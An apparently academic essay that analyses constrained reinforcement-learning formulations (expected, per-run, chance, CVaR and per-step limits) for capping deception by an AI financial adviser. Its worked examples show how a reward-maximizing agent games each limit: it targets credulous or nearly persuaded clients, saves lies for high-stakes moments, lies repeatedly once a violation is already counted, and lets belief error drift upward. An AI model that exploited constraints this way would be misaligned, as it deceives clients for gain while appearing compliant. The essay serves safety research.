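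The same researchers' simulations include an example of the allocation rule. With the largest of three tolerances, their car used its allowance on the first road of a trip to the office. In heavy pedestrian traffic there, it always drove at normal speed, although careful driving required a low speed. In light traffic it sometimes went over the speed limit, and on the later roads it followed the rules. There was one constraint, and the car randomized in one situation.

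### Gain per unit of cost

Importance affects the adviser's solution only through the ratio, so the solution isn't a general tendency to lie about important things. If the adviser had to support the major falsehood with 24 others, leaving the client with 25 false beliefs, the ratio would be 20/25, or 0.8, and the adviser would use the budget on routine matters first.

How the designer measures belief also changes the ratio. Suppose two clients will each invest in an insolvent fund, earning the adviser 1, if they become at least 85% sure that it is solvent. Both are naive observers with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but one starts with a belief of 0.30 that the fund is solvent and the other with 0.80. A lie raises these beliefs to 0.89 and 0.99. If the cost is the change in belief error, the first lie has a cost of 0.59 and the second about 0.19, so the ratios of reward to cost are 1.7 and 5.3. The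 adviser uses the budget on the client who was almost persuaded already. Perhaps that is fair, since the adviser did less to mislead that client, but both clients lose their money.

An obvious fix is to count false beliefs more heavily against the budget when they matter more. If the designer sets each weight equal to the adviser's gain, 20 for the major matter and 1 for each routine one, every ratio of gain to weight is 1 and the adviser is indifferent between matters. A budget of 0.5 then gives an expected gain of 0.5, whether the adviser tells a routine falsehood half the time or the major one with probability 0.025.

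When the agent is indifferent, the outcome depends on chance or on details of the software. The designer can break the tie with a second linear program that holds the reward at its maximum and minimizes something else, such as the chance of a lie about the major matter. Savas and colleagues do this for a different reason. Their agent can move through zero-cost states indefinitely, so after finding the minimum cost they solve again for the shortest behaviour that achieves it.

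An exact tie would not last long in practice. If the designer underestimated the adviser's gain and gave the major matter a weight of 18, the ratio would be 1.11 and the whole budget would go there again. Even so, a budget of 0.5 would allow the lie only 2.8% of the time, compared with 50% when every false belief had a weight of 1. The weight mainly works by making each major lie use more of the budget, which limits how often the adviser can tell it even if the adviser still prefers it. A weight of 40 would also lead the adviser to spend the budget on other matters.

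The adviser's gain is arguably the wrong thing to scale costs by anyway. If each cost equals the client's expected loss, the budget limits that loss, and the adviser favors the lies that earn it the most reward per unit of harm. It would choose a lie that gains it 20 and loses the client 5, a ratio of 4, before one that gains it 20 and loses the client 100, a ratio of 0.2. That order is hard to object to if the designer permits any harm at all.

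Someone still has to set the weights. The firm that runs the adviser knows what each lie is worth but would benefit from low weights. Clients can't weight a matter that nobody has mentioned, even though they know what a loss would mean. A regulator could set weights for broad classes of decision, but probably not for each conversation. Svegliato and colleagues let the developer set the penalties and the tolerance. They ask developers to seek continual feedback from the people affected and to publish the moral requirements they build in. They also suggest that the developer could impose several sets of requirements together when the people affected disagree.

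Setting separate budgets for major and routine matters adds rows to the linear program. A designer could set a budget of 0 for major matters and 1 for routine ones, without deciding how many routine deceptions equal a major one. Someone still has to decide which matters are major, and *ASSERT*'s test for a material false impression could be used for that.

### Averaging over people

In Wachi and colleagues' definition of a CMDP, the expectation is taken over the starting state as well as the agent's own random choices. If an agent talks to many people, the person it is talking to is part of that state, so a budget of 0.05 false beliefs per user limits only the average across users. With 1,000 users and one matter each, the agent can mislead 50 of them with certainty if it is honest with the other 950.

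The ratio rule determines which 50 users the agent deceives. Suppose there are 1,000 users, and deceiving one gains the agent 1, except for 50 users who are about to make a large decision, each of whom gains it 20. Deceiving those 50 gains the agent 1,000, while deceiving every user with 5% probability gains it an expected 97.5 for the same expected number of victims. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to work out who is worth deceiving. When the cost depends on belief, those users will include the credulous and the nearly persuaded.

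The designer can prevent this targeting by applying the expected budget to each user separately. Each of the 50 would then face a 5% chance of being misled, the same as everyone else. The linear program would need a constraint for every user, or at least for every type of user the agent can tell apart. If the agent can recognize types the designer did not list, it can still target people within a listed type.

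### Averaging over branches

Now suppose that a matter worth 20 to the adviser comes up in only one conversation out of ten, and that the budget is 0.1. Lying every time it comes up gives an expected deception of $0.1\times 1=0.1$, which the budget permits. The ratio of gain to deception is still 20, because the probability of 0.1 reduces both expected values equally. But a client for whom the matter comes up now has no protection, because the nine conversations without it keep the average within the budget.

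If the adviser solved its problem again once the matter had arisen, with the same budget of 0.1, it would lie only 10% of the time. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best at that point, so the problem is not time consistent. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call a problem time consistent if the decision rules chosen at the start remain optimal for every later problem.

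Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that limits on expected frequencies can break Bellman's principle, which holds in ordinary Markov decision processes and says that an optimal policy stays optimal from every state it can lead to. In Haviv's example, as Chong and colleagues retell it, "bad" states may take up at most 12.5% of the time on average. With probability 0.5, the process enters a region where it makes no decisions, earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a choice between action $a$, which earns 10 per step, and action $b$, which earns 20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states. An agent that started at this choice would take $b$, since 10% is within the limit. But from the beginning of the process, $b$ gives an average of $0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.1=0.15$, which is over the limit. The agent must therefore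 take $a$ because it might have entered the other region, even though it knows when it chooses that it did not.

Chong and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing the limit as the process unfolds. The original plan is still optimal at a later point if the limit there takes account of what happens in the other branches. If branch $y$ has probability $p_y$, and each other branch $i$ has probability $p_i$ and cost $c_i$ under the plan, the limit in $y$ works out as

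$$d_y=\frac{d-\sum_{i\neq y}p_i c_i}{p_y}.$$

In Haviv's example this limit is $(0.125-0.5\times 0.2)/0.5=0.05$, stricter than the original 0.125. The limit can also become looser. Chong and colleagues add an example in which a person wants to keep the chance of going broke below 0.3 and might win a lottery. With the numbers that Chow and Pavone use, the chance of winning is 0.1, a loser who saves goes broke with probability 0.2, and a winner who squanders the money goes broke for certain. The winner's limit is $(0.3-0.9\times 0.2)/0.1=1.2$. No probability exceeds 1, so a winner may do anything. The adviser's rare matter is similar, with a limit of $0.1/0.1=1$, which allows the adviser to tell one lie with certainty.

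The adjustment makes the plan consistent but no better for the client. It does stop the adviser from recalculating with a fresh budget each time. With the original ten matters and a budget of 1.5, an adviser that did not track what it had already used could put the spare 0.5 on each of the nine routine reports and then lie about the major matter, for an expected total of 5.5.

Chong and colleagues consider the relaxed limit in the lottery unreasonable and discuss two remedies. Haviv's remedy requires the limit to hold with probability 1, as a per-run budget does. This stops the lottery winner from squandering, but in Haviv's first example it permits no policy at all, because nothing the agent does can keep it out of the bad region. The other remedy keeps the average but takes it separately over each branch, and only over branches that depend on the agent's decisions. The adviser would then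 have an expected budget of 0.1 among the conversations in which the major matter arises, so it could lie in one in ten of them. The designer must think of each branch beforehand, which is hardest for rare branches.

Their principle that a constraint should cover only what the agent controls also affects the choice of baseline belief. If the cost is the level of belief error, a client who arrives misinformed and refuses to listen has the same effect as Haviv's bad region. That client uses up budget whatever the adviser does, so the adviser has to keep other clients' belief error lower to compensate.

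### The case for an average

The expected budget is popular despite these problems, partly because it is tractable. It adds only one constraint to a linear program, and because the deception cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, methods that estimate future reward can also estimate future deception. The program gets large once the state includes beliefs, but any other exact method would have the same problem.

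An expected budget can also usually be met. Some policy meets it as long as the least deceptive available policy stays within $d$ on average. This matters because even honest speakers are sometimes misunderstood. Suppose the client misreads 2% of the adviser's true reports, so ten reports produce 0.2 false beliefs on average. An adviser that has to make all ten reports can't guarantee a run with no false beliefs, but it can easily meet an expected budget of 0.5.

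The designer may have chosen 0.5 to leave a margin for misunderstandings, but an agent that maximizes reward will use the remaining 0.3 to lie if lying increases its reward. A lie about the major matter raises the adviser's expected cost from 0.02 to 1, so it can tell that lie with probability $0.3/0.98$, or about 31%. A better adviser, whom clients never misread, could tell it 50% of the time. An expected budget therefore doesn't distinguish errors from deliberate deception, unless the designer uses a baseline that excludes the errors.

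There is also an ethical case for a budget. Svegliato and colleagues model their tolerance on the theory of prima facie duties, which they trace to Ross's work of 1930. It holds that people have several basic moral duties that can conflict, and that none is absolute. A duty not to deceive might give way to a duty to protect someone from a violent pursuer, which a budget could allow but a ban on all deception would not. When their car had to stay out of every hazardous or inconsiderate state, it lost between 21% and 28% of the value of an unconstrained policy on the three trips they tested. With penalties and the largest tolerance, it lost between 7% and 19%. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the second version also penalized driving too slowly on quiet roads.

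The losses also fell as the tolerance rose, by a little less each time. On the first trip, they fell from 16.1% to 12.0% to 7.9% as the tolerance rose from 3 to 6 to 9, and the other two trips had the same pattern. The theory predicts this for any expected budget because the agent takes its best opportunities first, which makes each extra unit worth no more than the last.

But Ross's duties give way to other duties, whereas the car's duties gave way to a shorter journey. The budget is only as defensible as the reward the agent maximizes under it. If the reward measures the good an agent does for people, a thoughtful person might also use the deception where it gains the most. But the adviser's reward is a commission, so the same calculation leads the adviser to mislead whichever client brings in the most extra commission when deceived.

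## Budgets that hold on every run

Under an expected budget, an adviser can badly mislead one client if it is honest with enough others. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, raise the same objection in robotics, where an optimal policy can cause rare catastrophes and be overly cautious the rest of the time. They trained a simulated car to avoid hazards, once with a limit on average cost and once with a limit that counted only cost above the budget. The first car's average cost was slightly below the budget, but individual runs often went over it, and some cost more than twice the budget. The second car had almost no excess cost and lost relatively little reward.

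A designer who wants to protect each client has several alternatives to limiting the average. A per-run budget requires the total to stay within $d$ in every run, and an anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within $d$ at every moment. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any violation. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) limits the average total over the worst runs, such as the worst 10%.

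### The remaining budget as part of the state

An agent that must keep every run within a budget needs to know how much it has already used. Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, counting from step 0. Just before step $t$, the agent has

$$\eta_t=\gamma^{-t}\left(d-\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k\right)$$

left to spend, where the factor $\gamma^{-t}$ converts the remainder into the units of a cost at step $t$. The agent has spent nothing before step 0, so $\eta_0=d$. Writing the same expression for $t+1$ and taking out a factor of $1/\gamma$ gives

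$$\eta_{t+1}=\frac{\eta_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The next value of the remaining budget $\eta_t$ depends only on its current value and the current cost, so the agent can add $\eta_t$ to the state and doesn't need to track earlier costs. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do this and impose a prohibitive penalty whenever $\eta_t$ is negative, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with no separate constraint. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the same method to text generation without retraining the model. But the agent has to know each cost as it arises, so feedback that comes only after the conversation is again too late.

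Wachi and colleagues use this recurrence to rewrite a per-run budget as a limit on each step. Rearranging the definition of $\eta_t$ gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\gamma^k c_k\le d\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c_t\le\eta_t .$$

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a run stays within budget exactly when $c_t\le\eta_t$ at every step. The proof uses the correct sum, but the lemma as printed ends it at $t-1$, which would leave out the cost of the run's last step. In the adviser example, that step is the report on the major matter.

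A per-run budget is therefore a per-step limit whose threshold is the remaining budget. Unlike a fixed per-step limit, it lets unused allowance carry over. If the designer divides a budget of 1 equally among the adviser's ten reports, each report has a limit of 0.1 and the adviser can never lie. With a per-run budget of 1 and no discounting, the threshold stays at 1 until the adviser lies and is 0 from then on, so after nine honest reports the adviser can still lie in the tenth.

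Discounting makes the unused allowance grow. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a budget of 0.5, the budget rules out a lie in any of the first seven reports. The unused 0.5 grows to 1.05 by the eighth report and 1.29 by the tenth, so a budget that looks too small for a single lie permits one about the major matter. Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor for costs to 1 in all their tests of the method, and a designer limiting deception should probably do the same.

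Wachi and colleagues also rewrite the expected budget in this way, as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t]\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$ at every step. These thresholds depend on the policy, because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_t]$ is the budget the agent has left, averaged over all its possible runs. Suppose an adviser with an expected budget of 0.5 plans to lie about the first matter with probability 0.3 and then tell the truth until the tenth. Its threshold for the tenth report is 0.2, even in a conversation where it told the truth about the first. The designer therefore cannot set the thresholds before knowing the policy, and nobody can work them out from one conversation.

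An anytime constraint differs from a per-run budget only if costs can be negative. McMahan (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, with refuelling as a negative cost. The vehicle stops when its tank is empty, even if it would have had enough fuel on average or by the end of the trip. If a correction counted as a negative cost, an adviser with a per-run budget of 1 could tell three lies as long as it took back two before the conversation ended. Under an anytime constraint of 1, it would have to take back each lie before telling the next.

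### One lie or none

In the adviser example, a per-run budget of 1 allows one false report in every run. The adviser uses it on the major matter and gains 20. Any per-run budget below 1 rules out false reports entirely, because even one would exceed it. A per-run budget of 0.5 therefore protects the client as fully as a budget of 0, whereas an expected budget of 0.5 allowed the adviser to lie about the major matter half the time. Similarly, a per-run budget of 1.5 allows no more false reports than a budget of 1.

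McMahan proves that the best achievable reward under an anytime constraint can jump in this way when the budget changes slightly. He also proves that the agent gains nothing by randomizing, because for any randomized policy, some deterministic policy earns at least as much reward at no higher cumulative cost. If a lie would exceed the budget, the adviser can't get around the limit by tossing a coin to decide whether to lie, since any run in which it lies must itself be within budget.

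The ratio rule for expected budgets can also fail here. Suppose lie A gains 10 at a cost of 0.6, and lies B and C each gain 8 at a cost of 0.5. Lie A has the highest ratio of gain to cost, but telling it leaves only 0.4 of a per-run budget of 1, which isn't enough for another lie. Telling B and C instead gains 16. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. McMahan uses it to show that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The difficulty comes from costs that need many digits. Counting whole false beliefs keeps the problem manageable, while costs based on finely measured changes in belief may require rounding.

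Whether it is a defect to leave part of a budget unusable depends on what the constraint is for. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, describe an agent with a budget of 4 and three routes. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. A hard limit permits only the third, which they consider too conservative. If the budget applied only in expectation, the agent could take the higher-cost routes half the time and earn 5.5 on average. Their objection is reasonable for a delivery robot. But if the cost is a client's false belief, the lost reward may be only what the agent would have earned from lies the designer never wanted.

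### When the stakes arrive one at a time

The adviser knew from the start that the major matter would come last, but in most conversations the agent learns the stakes as it goes, so it has to decide whether to use its allowance now or save it. In a constructed example, an agent makes three reports. Before each, it learns how much it would gain from a false report, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The per-run budget permits one false report, and there is no discounting.

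The solution works backwards from the last step:

- **Step 3.** An unused allowance is worthless after this step, so the agent deceives whatever the stake. Its average gain is 0.5.
- **Step 2.** The agent can expect 0.5 by waiting, so it deceives only if the stake is above 0.5. Half the time it does, for an average of 0.75, and otherwise it waits. The value of reaching step 2 with the allowance intact is $0.5\times0.75+0.5\times0.5=0.625$.
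- **Step 1.** Waiting is now worth 0.625, so the agent deceives only if the stake is above that. The value of the whole problem is $(1+0.625^2)/2$, or about 0.695.

The agent reaches step 3 with its allowance unused in 31% of runs, and it then deceives the client even if it has almost nothing to gain. In a longer conversation, the agent is more selective at first. With ten reports, its threshold for deceiving is 0.85 at the first report and falls to zero at the last.

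By contrast, an agent with an expected budget of one false report deceives at any step where the stake is above 2/3, because a stake that high occurs once per run on average.

| False reports in a run | None | One | Two | Three | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run budget of 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.695 |
| Expected budget of 1 | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% | 0.833 |

The per-run budget stops the agent from deceiving a client two or three times, but it also ensures that the agent deceives every client once. Under the expected budget, three clients in ten avoid deception because nothing important comes up. An agent that maximizes reward will use its allowance before it expires, even if the designer meant it as a reserve for exceptional cases.

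An agent can do better under a budget if it remembers how much it has used. An agent that could not recall whether it had already deceived the client would have to choose one step in advance and deceive only then, for an average gain of 0.5. McMahan proves that policies without a record of past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, because they must either be too cautious or risk a violation. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state in a double-pendulum balancing task, the agent was too cautious, leaving much of its budget unused and performing the task worse.

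*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) allows the cap on the running total to change during the conversation, so the designer could try to use the cap to control when deception occurs. For example, a cap of 0 for the first two steps and 1 for the third would delay deception until the third step. But changing the cap cannot make an unused allowance expire. If the agent is allowed to lie at step 1, the cap at step 3 must be high enough to include that lie, so an agent that has not yet lied can lie at step 3 instead.

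### After the first violation

If honest mistakes count toward the budget, as with the client who misreads 2% of true reports, it is often impossible to guarantee that every run stays within it. A chance constraint allows for such mistakes by limiting how often runs may exceed the budget. If the misreadings are independent, an honest adviser exceeds a total of 1 in only 1.6% of conversations, well within a 5% limit.

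The usual joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during a run. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve control problems with this constraint by adding a binary variable to the state. The variable starts at 1 if the system is safe, changes to 0 at the first violation and never changes back. The constraint requires it to equal 1 at the end of the run with at least a given probability.

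For deception, this means that only the first lie in a conversation counts against the limit. Suppose that the client never misreads a report, that any false report counts as a violation, and that at most 5% of conversations may contain one. If an adviser lies about the major matter, that conversation already counts toward the 5%, so the adviser may as well lie about the other nine matters too. The best policy is to tell the truth throughout 95% of conversations and lie about everything in the other 5%. On average, it gains $0.05\times29=1.45$ and causes 0.5 false beliefs per conversation. Schmid and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in their problem never needs to mix more than two deterministic policies, which here are never lying and always lying.

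A chance constraint also changes when the agent lies. In the three-report example, an agent with a per-run budget often saved its lie for the end. Under a chance constraint of 5%, the same agent does best by starting early, because after the first lie, later ones don't count further against the constraint. It lies at step 1 if the stake is above 0.95, and then lies at steps 2 and 3 whatever the stakes. If the first stake is lower, it tells the truth throughout the conversation.

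Schmid and colleagues call some of these policies "controversial", because an agent may choose actions that are likely to violate safety when every safe action has a high cost. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, describe a delivery robot that must reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy sometimes gives up on the delivery to save energy. They instead count only the cost of safe runs, so the robot can't lower its cost by failing. In their simulations, this reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7.

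A designer could adapt the remedy by giving the adviser in the example no reward for any conversation that contains a lie, so that it would have no reason to start lying. Ignoring failed runs is harder to justify here. The 2026 paper points out that a crashed drone's battery use is irrelevant, but the commission from a deceived client is real money, and the firm that trains the adviser may not want to ignore it. The remedy also gives the adviser no reason to stop after a first lie, because nothing it does later in that conversation affects its reward.

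A limit on the expected number of lies is a cruder safeguard. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one lie is at most the expected number of lies, so a limit of 0.05 also keeps the share of conversations with any lie to at most 5%. The adviser would then lie only about the major matter, in 5% of conversations, and gain 1. This limit becomes more restrictive as conversations get longer, because a conversation with several lies counts several times in the expected number but only once in the probability.

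### The average of the worst runs

CVaR takes account of how bad a violation is. If $D$ is the total cost of a run and $q$ is the share of runs to count as the worst, then in a form equivalent to the one Sootla and colleagues give,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(D)=\min_{\nu}\left(\nu+\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,D-\nu)\big]\right).$$

The best $\nu$ is a total that separates the worst runs from the others, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst runs exceed $\nu$. For the adviser who lies about everything in 5% of conversations, half of the worst 10% of runs have ten false beliefs and the other half have none, so their average is 5. The formula gives the same result with $\nu=0$.

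If the designer limits the average of the worst 10% to 0.5, the adviser can lie about the major matter in 5% of conversations, for a gain of 1. Telling ten lies in each of 0.5% of conversations would also meet the limit, but would gain only 0.145. With the limit just below 1, the adviser can lie about the major matter in nearly 10% of conversations. At exactly 1, it can do so in every conversation, because the worst 10% then still average one lie each. CVaR thus removes the free lies but keeps the sudden jump of the per-run budget.

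CVaR also requires memory. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, explain that it depends on whole runs and cannot be calculated step by step from the original state. The classical solution is to add a continuous variable to the state. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which applies CVaR to rewards, starts this variable at a chosen threshold and subtracts each reward as it arrives. For costs, the agent would start at $\nu$ and subtract each cost. The variable is then like a remaining budget, except that it can become negative, after which each further lie adds to the excess.

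Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for a simpler limit, which fixes $\nu$ at the budget and bounds the expected excess above it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires did something similar with their car. With a budget of 1 and an expected excess of at most 0.05, the adviser could lie about the major matter in every conversation and add a routine lie in one conversation out of twenty.

The evidence is mixed on whether a strict CVaR limit can substitute in practice for a guarantee on every run. Sootla and colleagues compared their method with a CVaR limit at a level of 0.01, which presumably refers to the worst 1% of runs, since they describe it as an approximation to a guarantee for every run. The CVaR limit failed on a robot-arm task and was fairly competitive on two navigation tasks, but a significant number of runs still went over budget. Their own method also left a few navigation runs over budget,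 although in theory it allows none. The theoretical guarantee requires an infinite penalty for going over budget, and a trained agent faces only a large one.

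## Limits that hold at every step

An adviser with a cumulative limit on deception can save its allowance for the report where a lie gains the most. A per-step limit prevents this, because telling the truth at one step doesn't increase the allowance at another. But researchers use "state-wise" and "instantaneous" for conditions of quite different strength, so a designer who picks the wrong formula may get much less protection than they would expect from its name.

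### Three conditions with similar names

The weakest condition bounds the average cost at each time. Wachi and colleagues write it as $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t]\le w_t$ for every $t$, averaging over all the runs the policy could produce. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average cost in each state that the agent reaches, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c_t\mid s_t]\le w$. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the cost must be at most $w$ on every transition, with no averaging. At the same limit, the condition on every transition implies the condition on each state, which implies the condition on each time, but the reverse implications fail.

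In the adviser example, a limit of 0.05 has these effects:

| Condition | What the adviser may do | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average at each time | Make each report false in 5% of conversations, in any pattern | 1.45 |
| Average in each state | Make each report false with probability 5%, whatever happened before | 1.45 |
| Every transition | Tell only the truth | 0 |

Under either average, the adviser gains $0.05\times20$ from the major matter and $0.05\times9$ from the routine ones, for a total of 1.45. It causes 0.5 false beliefs per conversation, the same number as under an expected budget of 0.5, where it gained 10. The per-step limit cuts the chance of a lie about the major matter from one half to 5%, but the client also gets an average of 0.45 routine lies that the adviser wouldn't tell under the budget.

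A false report always counts as 1 here, so under the strict condition any limit below 1 rules out every lie. A limit of 1 allows all ten, for a gain of 29.

A limit on the average at each time can leave some clients with a much higher chance of being lied to than a limit in each state would allow. Suppose the tenth matter is major in one conversation out of ten and routine in the rest. Under a 5% limit on the average, the adviser can be honest whenever the matter is routine and lie half the time when it is major, since $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. If the limit applies in each state, every client faces at most a 5% chance of a lie, including those with a major matter. The limit in each state also stops the adviser from bunching its lies. The state includes what the client now believes, so an adviser that has just lied is in a different state from one that hasn't, and it must still keep the chance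 of another lie to 5%.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the same name for their constraint as the survey does, but define it with an expectation. A separate constraint for every transition takes too much computation in long problems, so they instead limit the expected value of the highest cost in a run. The agent keeps a record of the highest cost so far, much as it keeps track of a remaining budget. They present this as a rewriting of the per-step constraint, but it is stricter than a limit on each step's average cost. For the adviser, the highest cost in a run is 1 if the run contains any lie, so its expected value is the chance of at least one lie. If the adviser has an independent 5% chance of lying on each of ten reports, that chance is about 40%, far above the limit of 0.05. An adviser that lies about everything in 5% of conversations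 meets the limit exactly, as it did under the joint chance constraint.

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), an algorithm for safe robot control, gives "statewise" yet another meaning. It calls a policy statewise safe if the expected total cost stays within the limit from every feasible starting state, rather than on average over starting states. If each kind of client is a different starting state, each kind gets its own expected budget, which the adviser can still save for the major matter. The method needs a multiplier for every starting state, and *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a collection of such algorithms, computes them with a neural network.

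A designer can also vary the limit from step to step. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes along a road. With an average limit of 0 on the tenth report and 0.05 on each of the others, the adviser could lie only about routine matters, for a gain of 0.45. To set these limits, the designer has to know in advance which report will cover the major matter.

The choice between the conditions doesn't matter when the limit at every step is zero. If costs are never negative, an average of zero means that every cost is zero, so all three conditions rule out every lie and the adviser gains nothing. An expected budget of zero also rules out every lie. Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, use this to turn any per-step limit into a budget. They score a step 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't, and require the total score to be at most zero. Converting a budget into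 per-step limits fails when the budget is positive. As they point out, a video-game player may be able to survive a certain number of hits, but nobody can say beforehand when those hits should occur.

### Limits on messages, changes and levels

The kind of deception that a per-step limit still allows depends on whether the cost measures false messages, changes in the client's belief error, or the level of that error.

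The adviser can always satisfy a limit of zero false messages by keeping quiet, but this limit does not cover Mary's misleading truth or the charity worker's omissions.

A limit on changes covers misleading truths, but it allows gradual drift. If each step may raise the client's belief error by at most 0.05, the error can rise from 0.50 to 0.95 in nine steps without breaking the limit. Repeating a single false report can cause this drift, even when a naive observer barely trusts the adviser. With $\varepsilon=0.45$, the first report raises the error from 0.50 to 0.55. Each repetition raises it by slightly less, to 0.60, then 0.65, and eventually to 0.95 after fifteen reports.

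The same change in probability also means more near certainty than near 0.50. Raising the error from 0.50 to 0.55 takes evidence that is 1.2 times as likely if the false answer is right as if it is wrong. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes evidence that is 2.1 times as likely, and it halves the client's remaining doubt. A designer could limit the change in the odds at each step instead, but that only slows the drift, and stopping it takes a limit on the total. If the adviser may raise the error by at most 0.05 at each step and 0.10 over the whole conversation, it has to stop after two steps of 0.05.

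The effect of a per-step limit also depends on what counts as a step. If each message is a step, an adviser with a claim that would raise the error by 0.40 can try to spread it over eight messages. A designer might instead treat everything the adviser conveys about one question as a single step, but someone would then have to decide where one question ends and the next begins.

A limit on the level of a client's error stops drift at a fixed point. With a limit of 0.3, the adviser can't push anyone's error above 0.3, even gradually. But it can still raise a well-informed client's error from 0.02 to 0.30, which is a serious loss. If a client arrives with an error of 0.8, the limit is already exceeded before the adviser says anything.

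### Honest evidence that misleads

Even a candid report can break a limit on belief error. Suppose a client thinks a fund is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. An adviser runs a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the fund is solvent, and reports the result exactly. The client knows how accurate the test is and updates by Bayes' rule.

If the fund is solvent, the test passes it nine times in ten, and the client's probability for the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.9. One time in ten, the test fails the fund, and the probability falls to 0.1. This raises the client's belief error by 0.4, eight times a limit of 0.05, although the adviser did nothing wrong. The test is still well worth reporting, because doing so lowers the client's average error from 0.5 to $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$.

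The strict condition forbids the report because it must hold in every run, including runs where the test is wrong. This encourages the adviser to stay silent, which leaves the client's error at 0.5. The adviser could instead give a vague report, but to stay within the limit it would have to blur the result so much that the client's belief moved only to 0.55 or 0.45. Such a report is right only 55% of the time and lowers the average error from 0.5 to 0.495. The limit therefore prevents an honest mistake but removes nearly all the value of the test.

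A limit on the average rise in error can allow the adviser to report honestly, depending on what the average covers. If the designer counts rises in error and ignores falls, the average rise is $0.1\times0.4=0.04$, which is within the limit. But the state in the adviser example includes the truth about each matter. When the fund is solvent and the test has failed it, reporting the result always raises the error by 0.4, so a limit on the average in each state forbids the report. The designer therefore has to average over what the adviser doesn't know. After either result, the adviser knows only that there is a 10% chance that the test was wrong, so the expected rise is again 0.04.

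The designer could also judge the report by what the adviser knew, as Bertomeu and Cheynel do. After a failed test, the adviser is 90% sure that the fund is insolvent, and so is the client who hears about it. The gap between their beliefs is zero, so the honest report complies with any limit.

The two standards also give different results for lies. Suppose the fund fails the test, and the adviser reports that it passed. The client is now 90% sure that the fund is solvent. If the test was wrong, the client is better informed than an honest report would have left them, as with the guards in Sartre's story. The lie has then reduced the client's error when judged by the truth, but it has opened a gap of 0.8 when judged by what the adviser knew.

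A limit at every step seems better judged by what the adviser knows, because the adviser can then tell before speaking whether a report will comply. The drawback, as with the unopened accounts, is that an adviser can keep the gap at zero by never running the test. The truth is still useful for checking many conversations together. Clients who hear honest reports of this test should have an average error of about 0.18. If an auditor found a much higher figure, the adviser would need to explain it, even if no single report looked suspicious.

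### States with no honest way out

An agent can satisfy a limit at every step so far and still be bound to break it later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the safe set, which contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, which contains the states from which the agent's policy will keep satisfying them. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with emergency braking. A car heading for an obstacle too fast to stop has not hit anything yet, but no amount of braking will prevent a collision. In one of the paper's simulations, the controller planned only five steps ahead and braked fully too late to avoid the obstacle.

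Beliefs can produce the same kind of trap. In an invented case, a client asks the adviser to call only if the fund gets into trouble, and the adviser agrees. The fund is solvent and the client is 95% sure of it, so the belief error is 0.05, well within a limit of 0.3. Later the fund fails, and a court forbids the adviser to reveal or hint at the failure. If the adviser stays silent, the client's belief doesn't change, but its error jumps to 0.95. If the adviser calls, it must either lie or defy the court. The adviser had stayed within the limit until the fund failed, but it had made a mistake at the start by agreeing that silence would mean good news.

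*Safe Score Matching* finds such states by working backwards. Let $e(s)$ be the client's belief error in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the largest excess over the limit, now or later, when the agent does its best to keep that excess small. If each action leads to one definite next state $s'$, then

$$V(s)=\max\Big\{e(s)-w,\ \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

The agent can stay within the limit from $s$ exactly when $V(s)\le0$. If the failure and the court order are certain, then $V$ is $0.95-0.3=0.65$ as soon as the adviser has accepted the arrangement, although the current excess is $-0.25$. An adviser that calculated $V$ would therefore decline the arrangement.

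Real clients and funds are less predictable. Under the strict condition, a possible failure counts as much as a certain one, because the limit must hold in every run. A single remark that the client might misread can put a state outside the feasible set, however unlikely the misreading. An average would weight each outcome by its probability, which would restrict an honest adviser less but also let it accept some traps.

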